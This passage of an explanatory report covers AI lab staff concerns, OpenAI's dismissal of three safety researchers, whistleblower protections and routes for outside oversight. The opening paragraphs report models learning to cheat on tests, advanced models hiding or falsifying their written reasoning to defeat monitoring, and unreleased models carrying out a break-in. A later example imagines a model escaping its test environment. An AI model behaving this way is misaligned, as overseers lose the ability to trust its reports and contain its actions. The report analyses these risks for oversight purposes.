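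They are partly concerned about how companies train and monitor the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a capable model can learn to cheat when cheating gets a higher score. Researchers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Some of the most advanced internal models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version, which makes this check much less reliable.

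The staff disagree about what to do. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models. A third proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the company, but Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in supports this, since unreleased models carried it out.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are prepared to slow down. OpenAI has adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Staff concerns may have prompted either step, but managers might have taken it anyway. Several employees still told Mills they feared that executives would put profit first.

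Employees can force a company to act quickly, as when OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back within four days in 2023. But nearly all of them wanted him back, and his return protected the value of their shares. A campaign to stop a profitable model would divide the staff and could cost them a lot of money. Employees therefore probably have the most power when a company's leaders and researchers want the same thing, and the least when only a few specialists see a danger.

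### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

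The researchers dispute OpenAI's explanation and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

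Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break the rules on sharing information while sincerely trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce a legitimate rule more strictly against its critics. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the three told METR and how OpenAI has treated similar breaches.

Whatever the reason, other employees have learned that a mistake in dealing with an evaluator can end their career at OpenAI. Some will probably say less, which would make outside evaluation worse too, because METR needs employees who are willing to answer its questions. There is no sign that the dispute has changed a decision about any model.

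### What protects a whistleblower?

Since January 2026, SB 53 has banned frontier developers in California from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company and update them monthly on its response.

The protection covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to notice a problem may not be protected. It also covers only reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Reports to evaluators, journalists or shareholders aren't covered, so an employee fired for what they told METR would get little help from this part of the law. California could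 fix that by adding approved evaluators to the list of people who can receive protected reports.

The EU protects more people. Since August 2026, its general whistleblower law has covered employees and contractors who report violations of the AI Act. But most of the people who train the leading models work in California.

Under federal securities law, an employee who tells the SEC that a company misled investors can receive 10–30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. The law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, so Anthropic's staff gained a protection in November that OpenAI's staff mostly lack. It covers reports of false statements about safety, but probably not reports about a dangerous model that the company has described honestly.

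### Using these routes together

Shareholders can do more about safety when someone else supplies the information. Suppose a safety researcher at Anthropic reports through the company's anonymous channel that a model keeps escaping its test environment. Under SB 53, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that a report accusing a director need not go to that director. The warning should then appear in board papers, which shareholders can ask to inspect. If the directors ignored it and the model later caused a disaster, shareholders would have much better evidence that the board knew about the problem.

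Published frameworks can help investors in a similar way. Once a company has told the state how it tests its models, investors can compare that with what the company tells them. They can also use voluntary disclosures. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its bioweapon filters that had lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web. People who bought the stock in November could have read about the gap first, so they would probably have a claim only if Anthropic had falsely told them that it had closed it.

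Both examples depend on harm that has already happened or a problem that has lasted for months. A combination of Anthropic's trustees and METR would work more quickly, without involving shareholders. The trustees choose most of the company's directors but may lack the expertise to spot a missing test. METR has that expertise and now has people inside the company, but it can't stop a release. If the trustees had a standing arrangement to hear METR's concerns before each major release, they could warn the directors about a specific problem in time for them to act.
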